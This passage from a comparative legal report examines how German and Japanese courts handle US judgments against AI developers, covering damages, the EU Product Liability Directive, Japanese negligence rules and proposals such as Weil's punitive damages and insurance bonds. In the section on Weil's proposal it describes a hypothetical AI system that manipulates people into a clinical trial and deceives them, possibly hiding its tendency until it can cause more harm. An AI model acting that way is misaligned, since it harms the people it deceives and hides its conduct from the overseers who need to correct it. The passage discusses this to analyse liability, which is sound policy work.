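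The second limit removes punitive damages. The first could also reduce a very large Californian sum for humiliation, even though that sum only compensates the victim. A German court enforcing a Californian judgment has no such express power to reduce the compensation, and in 1992 the Federal Court of Justice enforced $200,000 for pain and suffering. The teacher might therefore collect more by winning in California and enforcing the compensation in Germany than by suing in Munich.

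### Japan's double test

Japanese courts would also start from Californian law for an injury in California, under the Act on General Rules for Application of Laws. But article 22 of that Act bars the claim if the facts would not be a tort in Japan, and it limits the victim to the damages or other remedies that Japanese law recognises. Japanese law does not recognise punitive damages, so a Japanese judge would not need to ask whether they are excessive.

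The first condition can defeat the whole claim. In 2002 Japan's Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the rule to a claim over a US patent. The defendant made card readers in Japan and exported them to its American subsidiary, and the patent holder argued that this induced infringement in the United States. US law governed the claim and might have supported it, but the act was not a tort under Japanese law, so the patent holder lost.

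The injured chatbot user could have the same problem. Under Californian strict liability, if it covers chatbots, she would not have to show that the developer was careless. Japan's strict product liability covers only physical products, so in Osaka she would probably have to prove negligence as well. Scholars also disagree about whether article 22 limits ordinary compensation to what a Japanese court would award in a domestic case.

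### Product liability for software in Germany

German law applies mainly to people injured in Germany. An American victim and a Munich developer can also agree after the injury to apply it, but the victim would seldom gain because German damages awards are low.

Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health or property must pay compensation. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a contaminated vaccine had killed thousands of a farmer's chickens. It held that once a victim proves a product was defective when it left the factory, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. Section 823 does not normally cover purely financial losses, so a shopkeeper who lost money because an AI invented tax deductions would have to rely on her contract or prove that the developer defrauded her.

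German courts have held developers responsible for what their models write. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from falsely stating that taxpayers' money financed the campaign group Campact. Two months later a Munich court held OpenAI liable because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics, and rejected the argument that users were responsible for the output because they wrote the prompts. Neither case concerned an injury, but a defendant in an injury case would probably also argue that the user was responsible.

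The larger change is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853. It makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer took every care, and it counts software as a product, whether installed or used through the cloud. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundestag 2026), replaces the Product Liability Act of 1989. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding 2026) dates the vote to 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports that parliament passed the law that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas 2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December 2026.

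The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old one covered products placed on the market before that day. Neither covered products released on 9 December itself. A correction, the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), closed the gap by changing the date to 8 December. AI models released earlier stay under the old law, which did not clearly cover software without a physical carrier. A substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update could bring an old chatbot under the new rules.

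The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and private data. It does not cover a lost job, a damaged reputation or the shopkeeper's fines. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone harmed by a model that LAION gives away would probably have to prove negligence, or sue a company that built a product with the model.

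### Whether a chatbot's answer is information

AI developers may have a defence that car makers lack, because the directive's recitals state that information is not a product, giving e-books and media files as examples. The EU Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was a service unrelated to the printed paper.

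A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine does something similar, and its developer will probably argue that only the words were wrong. The stronger argument is that the software itself produced those words, whereas a person wrote the newspaper article. How a model responds to a suicidal teenager results from its design, and the directive treats AI systems as software without exempting those that produce text. No court appears to have decided the question yet.

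### Disclosure and proof

The victim must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive helps her do so. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. American discovery is broader and also lets plaintiffs question managers under oath before trial.

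The directive also requires courts to presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut each presumption. CMS's *Expanded product liability from the end of 2026* (2025) advises companies to review their internal processes because of these rules.

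A plaintiff from California who sues in Munich cannot count on all of this. Under Rome II, the court applies its own law to evidence and procedure but takes legal presumptions from the law that governs the claim, which in her case is Californian law. She could ask a US court to order the disclosure of documents, because a federal statute allows such orders against people and companies in the United States for use in a foreign lawsuit. The developer's American sales company might have to comply.

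The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. People with financial losses, rejected job applicants and victims of defamation therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

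### Negligence in Japan

Japan's Product Liability Act applies only to manufactured or processed movable goods. METI concludes that it covers products containing software, but not AI or other software alone. A warehouse robot with a faulty model can therefore be defective. METI would extend this to a robot whose diagnostic AI runs on a remote server, if the two work as one system. The maker of a chatbot that people use through a browser faces only a negligence claim under article 709 of the Civil Code.

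To win, the victim must show that the developer could have foreseen the harm and failed in a duty to avoid it. METI distinguishes AI that assists human judgment from AI that replaces it. When a person makes the final decision, the developer is rarely liable to third parties. METI's example is a 2018 ruling from Fukushima about a car navigation system that guided a driver onto a narrow, overgrown road where branches scratched the car. The court rejected the claim against the manufacturers because the driver could see the road and should have used their own judgment.

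A chatbot developer would compare a user who dies by suicide to that driver. The comparison is weak because a person in a mental health crisis, unlike a driver on a bad road, may have lost normal judgment, and the chatbot may have contributed to that. METI also leaves room for liability if a company failed to explain something users needed to know, or released a product without suitable safeguards despite a high risk of harm. Records showing that managers knew about conversations on self-harm would support a claim about missing safeguards.

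Where AI replaces human judgment, METI expects more from the developer. In one hypothetical case, a customer-service agent relies on a website and tells a customer that an online course qualifies for a public subsidy, contrary to the seller's own files. METI would ask whether the developer designed the agent to handle outside information properly and told the seller when a human should step in. A developer that follows the government's voluntary guidelines for AI businesses is less likely to be negligent, but following them does not rule out negligence.

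The guidance is not binding, and its hypothetical cases do not include open-source AI or a chatbot that harms its own user. METI wrote it because companies had cited unclear liability as a reason to hold back from AI. Japan's liability rules may change. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has studied what the EU directive means for the Japanese Act. *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) reports that a government panel began work in November 2026 on liability for AI agents and relief for victims, and aims to report as early as June 2027.

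### A case that turns on probability

METI gives an example that shows how much the standard of proof matters. An AI system that inspects food for foreign objects should have caught 90 per cent of them but caught only 70 per cent, and a consumer swallows one that it missed. Nobody can tell whether a proper system would have caught that object. Out of every 100 objects, the inadequate system misses 30 and a proper one would have missed 10. If the proper system would have caught everything the inadequate one did, the chance that the shortfall caused the injury is about 20 in 30, or 67 per cent.

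In California, a 67 per cent probability of causation would be enough for full compensation. Germany's ordinary standard is much higher, but under the new product liability rules a court could presume causation once the victim shows that it is likely. Japan requires "a high degree of probability", and 67 per cent may not be enough.

In cases about Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, some Japanese courts multiplied the damages by the probability that the plaintiff had the disease. An Osaka court used rates from 15 to 40 per cent in 1994. Under this method, the injured consumer would receive 67 per cent of her loss. METI considers the method suitable only for narrow situations. It is also cautious about other ways of easing the burden of proof, such as presuming negligence, which courts have done in medical cases when a doctor ignored the instructions on a drug's package.

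The victim can ask a Japanese court to order the developer to produce documents. If the developer refuses, the court may accept her account of what the documents contain and, in extreme cases, her account of the disputed fact. The developer can resist by claiming a technical secret, and the judge then weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. METI's experts worried that developers would prefer to settle, and that the information needed to make AI safer would therefore never come out.

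### Whether the state can punish the developer

German and Japanese judges leave punishment to the state, but the two states have very different powers over AI developers.

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. These include exploiting someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, which might cover some chatbots for teenagers. The limit for most other breaches is €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, the two limits are about $910 million and $390 million, both well above the $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. For small companies, the lower figure applies, so a Munich start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €1.4 million.

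Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. National authorities oversee most other AI systems, and the German government chose the Federal Network Agency to do this. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of the Act's duties. Those for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider yet.

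The AI Act protects people in Europe, so it largely does not apply if a Munich developer sells a product only to Americans and nobody uses its output in the EU. German criminal law could fill part of the gap, because a manager whose negligence in Munich kills someone in Ohio has also committed the offence in Germany. The company could then face a fine of up to €5 million, or €10 million if the manager acted intentionally, and the authorities can exceed these limits to take away the profit. It is unclear whether a German prosecutor would investigate a death in Ohio.

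Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), only one of its 28 articles is effectively addressed to companies. The government can investigate AI providers and give them guidance, but for now it cannot fine them under the Act for ignoring that guidance.

On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill to add penalties to Japan's AI law, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the planned maximum at ¥100 million (about $628,000) for companies that disobey government orders, and a year in prison for individuals. The maximum for companies is little more than half of Northcon's $1,125,000 in punitive damages. The penalties would apply only to companies, including foreign ones, that fail to report or to obey orders, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る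 海外事業者も対象* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞.

The bill is mainly about cyberattacks and terrorism, and would do little about a chatbot that encourages suicide or invents tax deductions. Other laws could apply. Japanese prosecutors can charge individual managers, but not the company itself, with negligence causing death, and regulators can impose a surcharge on a company that misleads Japanese consumers in its advertising.

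A creditor could not win an enforcement case in Tokyo by pointing to these gaps, because the Japanese Supreme Court's rule about who may punish applies even when nobody does. Defenders of the rule can also argue that Japan's parliament deliberately chose guidance over punishment, and that a Californian jury should not reverse that choice. This argument is weaker when the victim lives in California, because Japan's parliament was not deciding how to protect her.

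### The same death in three courts

Suppose a 16-year-old boy dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his parents sue the developer. In each version of the case, the family lives in the country where it sues, so the court applies its own law, and the parents prove their claim:

| Item | California | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parents must prove | A defect or negligence, plus malice for punitive damages | A defect | Negligence |
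| Loss of their son | $5 million | €20,000 | ¥25 million ($157,000) |
| His lost future earnings | Usually little | Usually nothing | ¥68.5 million ($430,000) |
| Funeral | $15,000 | €10,000 | ¥1.5 million ($9,000) |
| Punitive damages | $5 million | None | None |
| Total | About $10 million | €30,000 (about $35,000) | ¥95 million (about $600,000) |

The Californian figures are assumptions, because jury awards vary too much for any sum to be typical. The Californian punitive damages belong to the son's own claim, which his parents inherit. The German figure for the parents' loss is based on the bereavement payment that parliament introduced in 2017. Courts use about €10,000 per close relative as a guide. The Japanese figure comes from the scale that courts use for traffic deaths, which allows ¥20 million to ¥25 million for a child, including compensation for the parents' own distress.

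Most of the Japanese total comes from a rule that treats the son's lost earnings as his own claim, which his parents inherit. The calculation assumes an average male wage of ¥5.7 million a year from 18 to 67. The court deducts half for his living costs and discounts the rest at 3 per cent a year. German law compensates relatives only for support that the dead person would have owed them, and parents can rarely show that a 16-year-old would have had to support them.

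The German total could be higher, because the parents inherit their son's claim for his suffering before he died, and a parent who becomes ill from grief has a separate claim. But it would probably still be far below the Japanese sum, and the Californian compensation is more than 100 times the German sum. A German family therefore loses as much from lower ordinary compensation as from the absence of punitive damages, although only punitive damages offend German public policy. A Californian family with a $5 million compensatory judgment could probably enforce all of it against a Munich developer, while a Munich family received €30,000 for the same loss.

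If the Californian family sued in Munich instead, the judge would apply Californian law to the parents' loss and could in principle award millions. German judges have little experience with such large awards and would set the amount without a jury, so it would probably be lower than in California. A court in Osaka might limit the award further under article 22. The family would usually do better to win in California and enforce the compensatory part of the judgment abroad.

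Suing in the developer's home court is better if an American court has no jurisdiction over the developer, as may happen with a free model from a small laboratory. It may also be better if the family cannot wait. John Doe waited seven years after his Californian judgment for a final ruling in Germany, and Northcon waited fifteen in Japan.

Legal costs matter more when the claim is small. In Germany the loser pays the winner's lawyer at statutory rates. For a €30,000 claim, court fees and both sides' lawyers cost about €7,500 in total at first instance. A plaintiff from outside the EU may also have to deposit security for the developer's costs. In Japan each side generally pays its own lawyer, but courts in tort cases usually add about 10 per cent to the damages for the winning plaintiff's legal fees, or about ¥9.5 million on damages of ¥95 million. The court fee for a claim of that size is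 roughly ¥300,000.

A German lawyer who charges the statutory rate earns about €3,000 from the parents' case, which would not pay for an expert to examine a language model. Few families could use the new disclosure rules at that rate unless they had legal insurance or a lawyer who accepted a loss. Since 2023, German consumer associations have been able to sue a company for compensation on behalf of many people with similar claims, which would spread the cost of the expert over all of them.

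## Designing liability rules that work across borders

A legislator who wants AI developers to bear the full cost of the harm they risk can increase the damages developers pay when they lose in court, or make it easier for victims to win. German and Japanese courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, which take the first approach, but they have no such objection to rules that help more victims win compensation.

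### The deterrence formula

If a fault in an AI product injures ten people who each lose $10 million, and only one of them wins a judgment, the developer has caused $100 million of harm but owes only $10 million in compensation. The other nine may not know that software caused their injuries, or may be unable to afford to prove it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, describes this as systematic underenforcement.

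The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell worked out the standard correction in 1998. If a harm H leads to payment only with probability p, the damages in the successful cases must total:

**D = H / p**

If H = $10 million and p = 0.1, D is $100 million, made up of $10 million in compensation and $90 million in punitive damages. The developer then pays an average of $10 million per injury, which equals the harm.

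If the winner can collect only the $10 million in compensation, the developer pays an average of $1 million per injury. A developer that pays only compensation always bears the fraction p of the harm, here a tenth. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would have prevented all ten injuries. A developer that expects to pay $100 million will buy it, but one that expects to pay $10 million will not. The Osaka developer in the earlier example will not buy it either, because a patient creditor could collect only $40 million from it.

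Punitive damages apply this formula badly even inside the United States. The formula requires a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of (1 − p)/p, which is 9 to 1 when one victim in ten wins and 99 to 1 when one in a hundred does. The single-digit limit in *State Farm* therefore stops the formula from working when p is much below 0.1. Under the 1-to-1 limit that *State Farm* suggests for large losses, it would work only when at least half of the victims win. States also reserve punitive damages for malice or something close to it, although a merely careless developer also benefits when victims do not sue.

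If a legislature raised p from 0.1 to 0.5, the formula would require only $20 million per successful case. A developer that paid only compensation would bear half the harm instead of a tenth, and creditors could enforce all of that compensation in Germany or Japan.

### Weil's proposal for risks that nobody can insure

The formula also works only if the developer can pay. A company has no financial reason to care about liability beyond its assets. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any insurance policy, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to award them.

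In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that courts treat the development of frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that the developer owes compensation however careful it was. Courts would also award punitive damages for uninsurable risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. A court can order compensation for those patients. But the system also deceived people in a way its owners did not intend, and a more capable system with the same tendency might hide it until it could do far more damage. Weil would use punitive damages to make the developer pay for having taken that larger risk.

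If a catastrophe would cost L and developers can expect n such warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages for each warning shot must be L/n. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the damages would be $10 billion per warning shot if developers can expect 1,000 of them, but $1 trillion if they can expect only ten, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that requiring approval before release, as for medicines, may be necessary if warning shots are rare.

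*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) raises four objections. The award may violate due process, the small harms that correlate with catastrophe may be hard to identify, courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently, and developers might think it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. The due process objection looks the most serious. *Philip Morris* bars juries from punishing a defendant for injuring people who are not in court, and that includes nearly everyone a catastrophe might have killed. A plaintiff could answer that the award punishes the risk itself, which makes the conduct more blameworthy. But a sum calculated from millions of hypothetical deaths would be hard to describe as anything other than punishment for harm to others.

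Developers might also learn to prevent the warning shots without reducing the larger risk. The drug company could install a filter that blocks manipulative messages but leave the system as deceptive as before. Weil concedes this danger in a reply to a reader of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an online post. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This is the right test in principle, but jurors would have to estimate how a safety measure would change the probability of something that has never happened.

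Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give tort law a smaller role, mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil rejects this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

No kind of punitive award looks less enforceable in Germany and Japan than Weil's. German courts make an exception for punitive damages that compensate for an actual loss, but here the loss has not happened. Japanese courts object to any payment to victims that is meant to deter, and Weil's award has no other purpose. A patient with a $1 million injury and a $10 billion punitive award could collect only $1 million in either country, about 0.01 per cent of the judgment. Courts in Spain, France and Italy would probably also refuse to enforce the punitive award, because it is 10,000 times the injury and is acceptable only if the judge compares it with the risk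 instead.

Weil recognises that collecting from a foreign developer may be difficult if it has no assets in the country where the injury happened, and proposes treaties on reciprocal enforcement as a first step. Ordinary treaties would not be enough, because they normally keep the public policy exception. For now, Weil's liability proposal could work only against developers with most of their property in the United States.

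### Four questions for the alternatives

Each of the alternatives below has a different weakness. The answers about German and Japanese courts are predictions from cases that did not involve AI:

| Rule | Would a German or Japanese court enforce it? | Who pays | Who gets the money | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller compensation, itemised | Yes | Developer | Victim | Many victims never sue |
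| Surrender of profits | Partly | Developer | Victim | The developer made no profit |
| Punitive award shared with the state | No | Developer | Victim and state | The court sees two penalties instead of one |
| Fine with payments to victims | Not the fine, but perhaps the payments | Developer | State and victims | The fine uses up the American assets |
| Insurance or bond in the United States | No need to ask, up to the sum secured | Insurer or developer | Victim | The sum is too small |
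| US agent, with loss of market access | It need not enforce the ban | Developer, if it wants to stay | Victim, if the developer pays | The developer earns nothing from Americans |

### Fuller compensation and easier proof

A legislature can widen the list of losses that a victim may claim. It could let relatives claim for grief, make the developer pay for years of future therapy, and require juries to state each sum separately. The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, goes some way towards this. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury and emotional distress as well as physical injury, so the shopkeeper could claim her fines.

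The bill would also let winning plaintiffs recover reasonable lawyers' fees. If a lawyer takes 40 per cent of a $10 million award, the victim keeps $6 million. If the court instead orders the developer to pay $4 million in fees, the victim keeps the full $10 million and can enforce $14 million in Osaka. Japanese courts have enforced a Californian fee order well above local levels.

Compensation cannot exceed the loss, so it cannot include the formula's 1/p factor, which raises damages to account for the chance that a developer escapes liability. A legislature might try to avoid this limit by calling a punitive sum "compensation to society". That would probably fail in Japan, where the Supreme Court looked at the purpose of the award. It would also be risky in Germany, although German judges are reluctant to question a foreign court's label.

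Raising p works better, and several American proposals would do it by making cases easier to win. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Courts could infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, and terms of service could not waive users' rights. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would require frontier developers to pay compensation for catastrophic harm without proof of a defect or fault. Such harm includes 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. Every developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole sum but could recover shares from the others.

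The model bill does not mention punitive damages, which makes a judgment under it easier to enforce in Germany or Japan. Its reach would cause more trouble, because the bill would apply wherever someone in the state could access the AI model, while a German or Japanese judge would apply their own country's test of whether the US court had jurisdiction. A judgment for a victim injured in the state would normally pass that test, but one for a victim injured elsewhere might not.

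Federal lawmakers disagree about how much a victim should have to prove. At a Senate hearing on hacking by AI agents, Hawley proposed liability for reckless design, while Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged strict liability (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness is hard to prove from outside a company, so Ohm's rule would raise p further. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate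 Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would lower p instead. It would protect a developer from liability for harm above thresholds close to the model bill's (100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage) if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Victims of a merely negligent developer that had published those reports would then have no judgment to enforce in Germany or Japan. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

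### Surrender of profits

A court can order a developer to hand over what it gained from the wrong, such as the subscription fees it earned by lying or the money it saved by skipping tests. German judges can calculate copyright damages from the infringer's profit, and they already consider profit in privacy cases, so they would probably enforce such an order against a developer that had cloned an actress's voice. German law has no similar rule for injury cases, so it is uncertain whether they would enforce the order there.

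Japan looks less favourable. Its patent and copyright laws presume that the infringer's profit equals the owner's loss, but only as a way of estimating that loss. A Japanese court would therefore probably refuse to enforce the part of an order that clearly exceeded what the victim had lost.

This rule cannot deter on its own either. If the developer gains $1 million from each wrong and must surrender it one time in ten, it keeps an average of $900,000 per wrong. AI companies may also have no profit to surrender. OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue in 2025, so a rule that counted only net profit would take nothing from it. A legislature would do better to base the amount on revenue from the product or the cost the developer avoided.

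### Awards shared with the state or with other victims

Lutzi reports that Catherine Sharkey cites the one-award rule, along with state laws that take a share of punitive awards, as a sign that punitive damages now serve society more than the plaintiff. Under the one-award rule, a company pays a single punitive award for one course of conduct. This would help a chatbot maker facing hundreds of similar suits, and it addresses part of the German concern about repeated punishment. It also rewards whichever plaintiff reaches a verdict first.

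Neither kind of law would persuade a German or Japanese court to enforce the award, because the money still punishes.

In the example of the ten injured people, however, the $90 million in punitive damages equals what the other nine lost. If they join one class action and prove their losses, a court can award the ten a total of $100 million in compensation and no punitive damages. *Philip Morris* is no obstacle because the class members are before the court, and the developer pays for the full harm. A German or Japanese court could still question whether the American procedure was fair to absent members and to the defendant. It might also refuse to enforce the part of an award meant for victims nobody can identify, especially if the American court sent the remainder to a charity. A legislature that wants such judgments to be enforced abroad should require the court to name the victims or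 set a clear method for proving claims, and to return unclaimed money to the developer, although returning it weakens deterrence somewhat.

### Fines with payments to victims

Florida's attorney general wants legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. A German or Japanese court would not collect the fines or appoint the monitors. It might enforce the payments to victims if the American court ordered them as compensation for named people, in amounts based on their losses. Payments into a fund that officials could distribute as they chose would look like part of the penalty.

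Unlike punitive damages, a fine is a separate debt to the state, so Japan's crediting rule should not apply to it. If Florida took the Osaka developer's $30 million in American property as a fine, the victim should still be able to collect her $10 million in Osaka, whether she or Florida collected first. The developer would pay $40 million without the victim having to wait. No Japanese court has ruled on such a case, and if Florida passed part of the fine on to the victim, a judge might count that part as compensation.

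The same arrangement could hurt victims if the developer has little property in its home country, because the state and the victims would compete for its American assets. The statute should therefore rank compensation ahead of the fine.

### Insurance and bonds held in the United States

A legislature can avoid foreign courts by requiring developers to place money in the United States before they sell there. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs accidents at nuclear power plants. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that clear liability and mandatory insurance would also encourage AI insurers to study the risks and reward safer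 designs.

Weil objects that the nuclear law caps liability, and a cap serves compensation better than deterrence. Trout agrees that the price of indemnity matters. The government based its nuclear indemnity fees on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator paid the same however carefully it ran the plant. Trout would instead charge AI developers a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts and developers about the risk. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Developers would have to take part, and the fees would support safety research.

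A German or Japanese court would probably treat Trout's fee as a foreign public charge and decline to collect it. A training run in Osaka is also outside American control. The United States could collect from a foreign developer only by making payment a condition of selling the model in the US market.

Some states, including California, do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so a compulsory policy there would cover the formula's $10 million in compensation but none of its $90 million in punitive damages. A cash deposit, or a bond that the developer has to repay, would cover both and leave the cost with the company that caused the harm. The bond issuer would want collateral, because a Tokyo court might refuse to make the developer reimburse a punitive payment.

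The bond has to cover the full $100 million. If it covered only $90 million, leaving the creditor to enforce the other $10 million in Osaka, the crediting rule would treat the payment from the bond as compensation and she would have nothing left to collect there. At an assumed price of 1.5 per cent a year, the bond would cost $1.5 million annually, plus the collateral. Google could easily pay this, but a Munich start-up might give up its American customers instead. Harvard's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, which would spare most small companies. Regulators would then need reliable ways to measure those capabilities.

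An article on the legal website Lawfare proposes that frontier AI companies share liability for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them can pay, so that each has a reason to monitor the others. A court in Munich might hesitate to make a local developer pay for a competitor's accident unless the developer had agreed to join the scheme. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) examines pooled funds for cross-border harms and doubts that rival states will readily create one. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI risks in fields that, unlike vaccination, do not clearly produce a public good.

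### American agents and access to the American market

Title IV of the AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States to receive court papers, and to register the agent with the Attorney General, before making an AI system available there. A developer that failed to do this could not deploy its product in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it from doing so.

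A plaintiff who can hand the complaint to an agent in the United States no longer risks a Japanese court refusing to enforce the judgment because the complaint was served by post. But the agent does not have to hold any money or guarantee the developer's debts, and the bill does not state that appointing an agent amounts to accepting the jurisdiction of American courts. Congress could add a provision saying so. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that treats a company's registration in the state as consent to be sued there. German and Japanese judges would still apply their own tests, and might not accept consent that a statute required for claims unconnected with the state.

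Section 302 of the bill probably matters more. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the victim can hold the deployer, the business that runs the AI system, liable to the same extent as the developer. The deployer can then claim the money back from the developer. An American clinic that used a Japanese model would pay the injured patient and then seek reimbursement in Osaka. A Japanese court would probably enforce that claim because it covers a real loss, like the reimbursement that Italy's highest court enforced in 2017 over a defective helmet. Clinics would also start asking foreign suppliers for proof of insurance.

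The Future of Life Institute's model bill does the opposite and exempts independent deployers, on the grounds that they have little ability to test the underlying models. This is fairer to the clinic, but it leaves the patient with only the ordinary law if the developer is out of reach. Holding deployers liable also fails when a person downloads a free model and runs it at home, because there is no business between the user and the publisher.

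The bill lists damages, restitution, lawyers' fees and civil penalties among its remedies, but not punitive damages. Since it would override only conflicting state law and would let states give stronger protection, plaintiffs could probably still seek punitive damages under state law.

A legislature could go further than the bill and ban a developer from the American market until it pays a final judgment. This would not require a German or Japanese court to enforce anything. Like the threat of further seizures, the ban would influence only a developer that earns enough from Americans to want to stay. It would be harsh on a developer that reasonably disputes the judgment, so it should allow time for appeals and perhaps payment in instalments. Courts would also need the power to make American app stores and hosting companies enforce the ban, since a foreign publisher might ignore an order addressed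 to it.

The AI LEAD Act has five sponsors and has seen no action since its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Durbin leaves the Senate at the same time. Its ideas may return, because Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

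### A treaty on proportionate awards

The Hague Judgments Convention lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages. Countries could instead agree to enforce them up to a fixed limit, such as the amount of compensatory damages. A treaty could also settle questions that Spanish and French courts have left unclear, including whether lawyers' fees count as part of the loss. It could exclude awards for conduct that a regulator has already fined, which would answer the objection that defendants are punished twice.

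The gain would be modest. In the example, the creditor could collect $20 million in Osaka instead of $10 million. If one victim in ten wins, the developer would then bear a fifth of the harm. Raising p to 0.5 without any treaty would make it bear half.

A treaty that required enforcement would face considerable obstacles. The German court connected its refusal with the rule of law, so such a treaty might be challenged as unconstitutional. Germany would probably have to negotiate through the EU, which joined the Hague Judgments Convention for its members. The United States has not ratified even that convention. Lutzi counts Brazil, Poland and the Czech Republic among the countries whose highest courts now take a more flexible view, but thinks it may be too early to call this a global trend. A smaller agreement among countries that already enforce some punitive awards, such as Spain, Italy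 and South Korea, would be easier to reach but would not change the German or Japanese position.

### The case for keeping the refusals

German and Japanese courts' refusal to enforce punitive damages protects developers against excessive awards that survive review in the United States. That review is stricter than it used to be, but it depends on an appeal that a small foreign developer may not be able to afford, and a default judgment may never be reviewed. The victim still collects compensatory damages.

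The refusals also let each country make its own choice about punishment. The United States likewise refuses foreign judgments that conflict with its principles. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless it is consistent with the First Amendment or the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does. Most states' laws on enforcing foreign judgments exclude fines and penalties. Many American legislators who want a court in Osaka to enforce Californian punitive damages would still want a public policy exception if a court in San Francisco were asked to enforce a Chinese punitive award against OpenAI.

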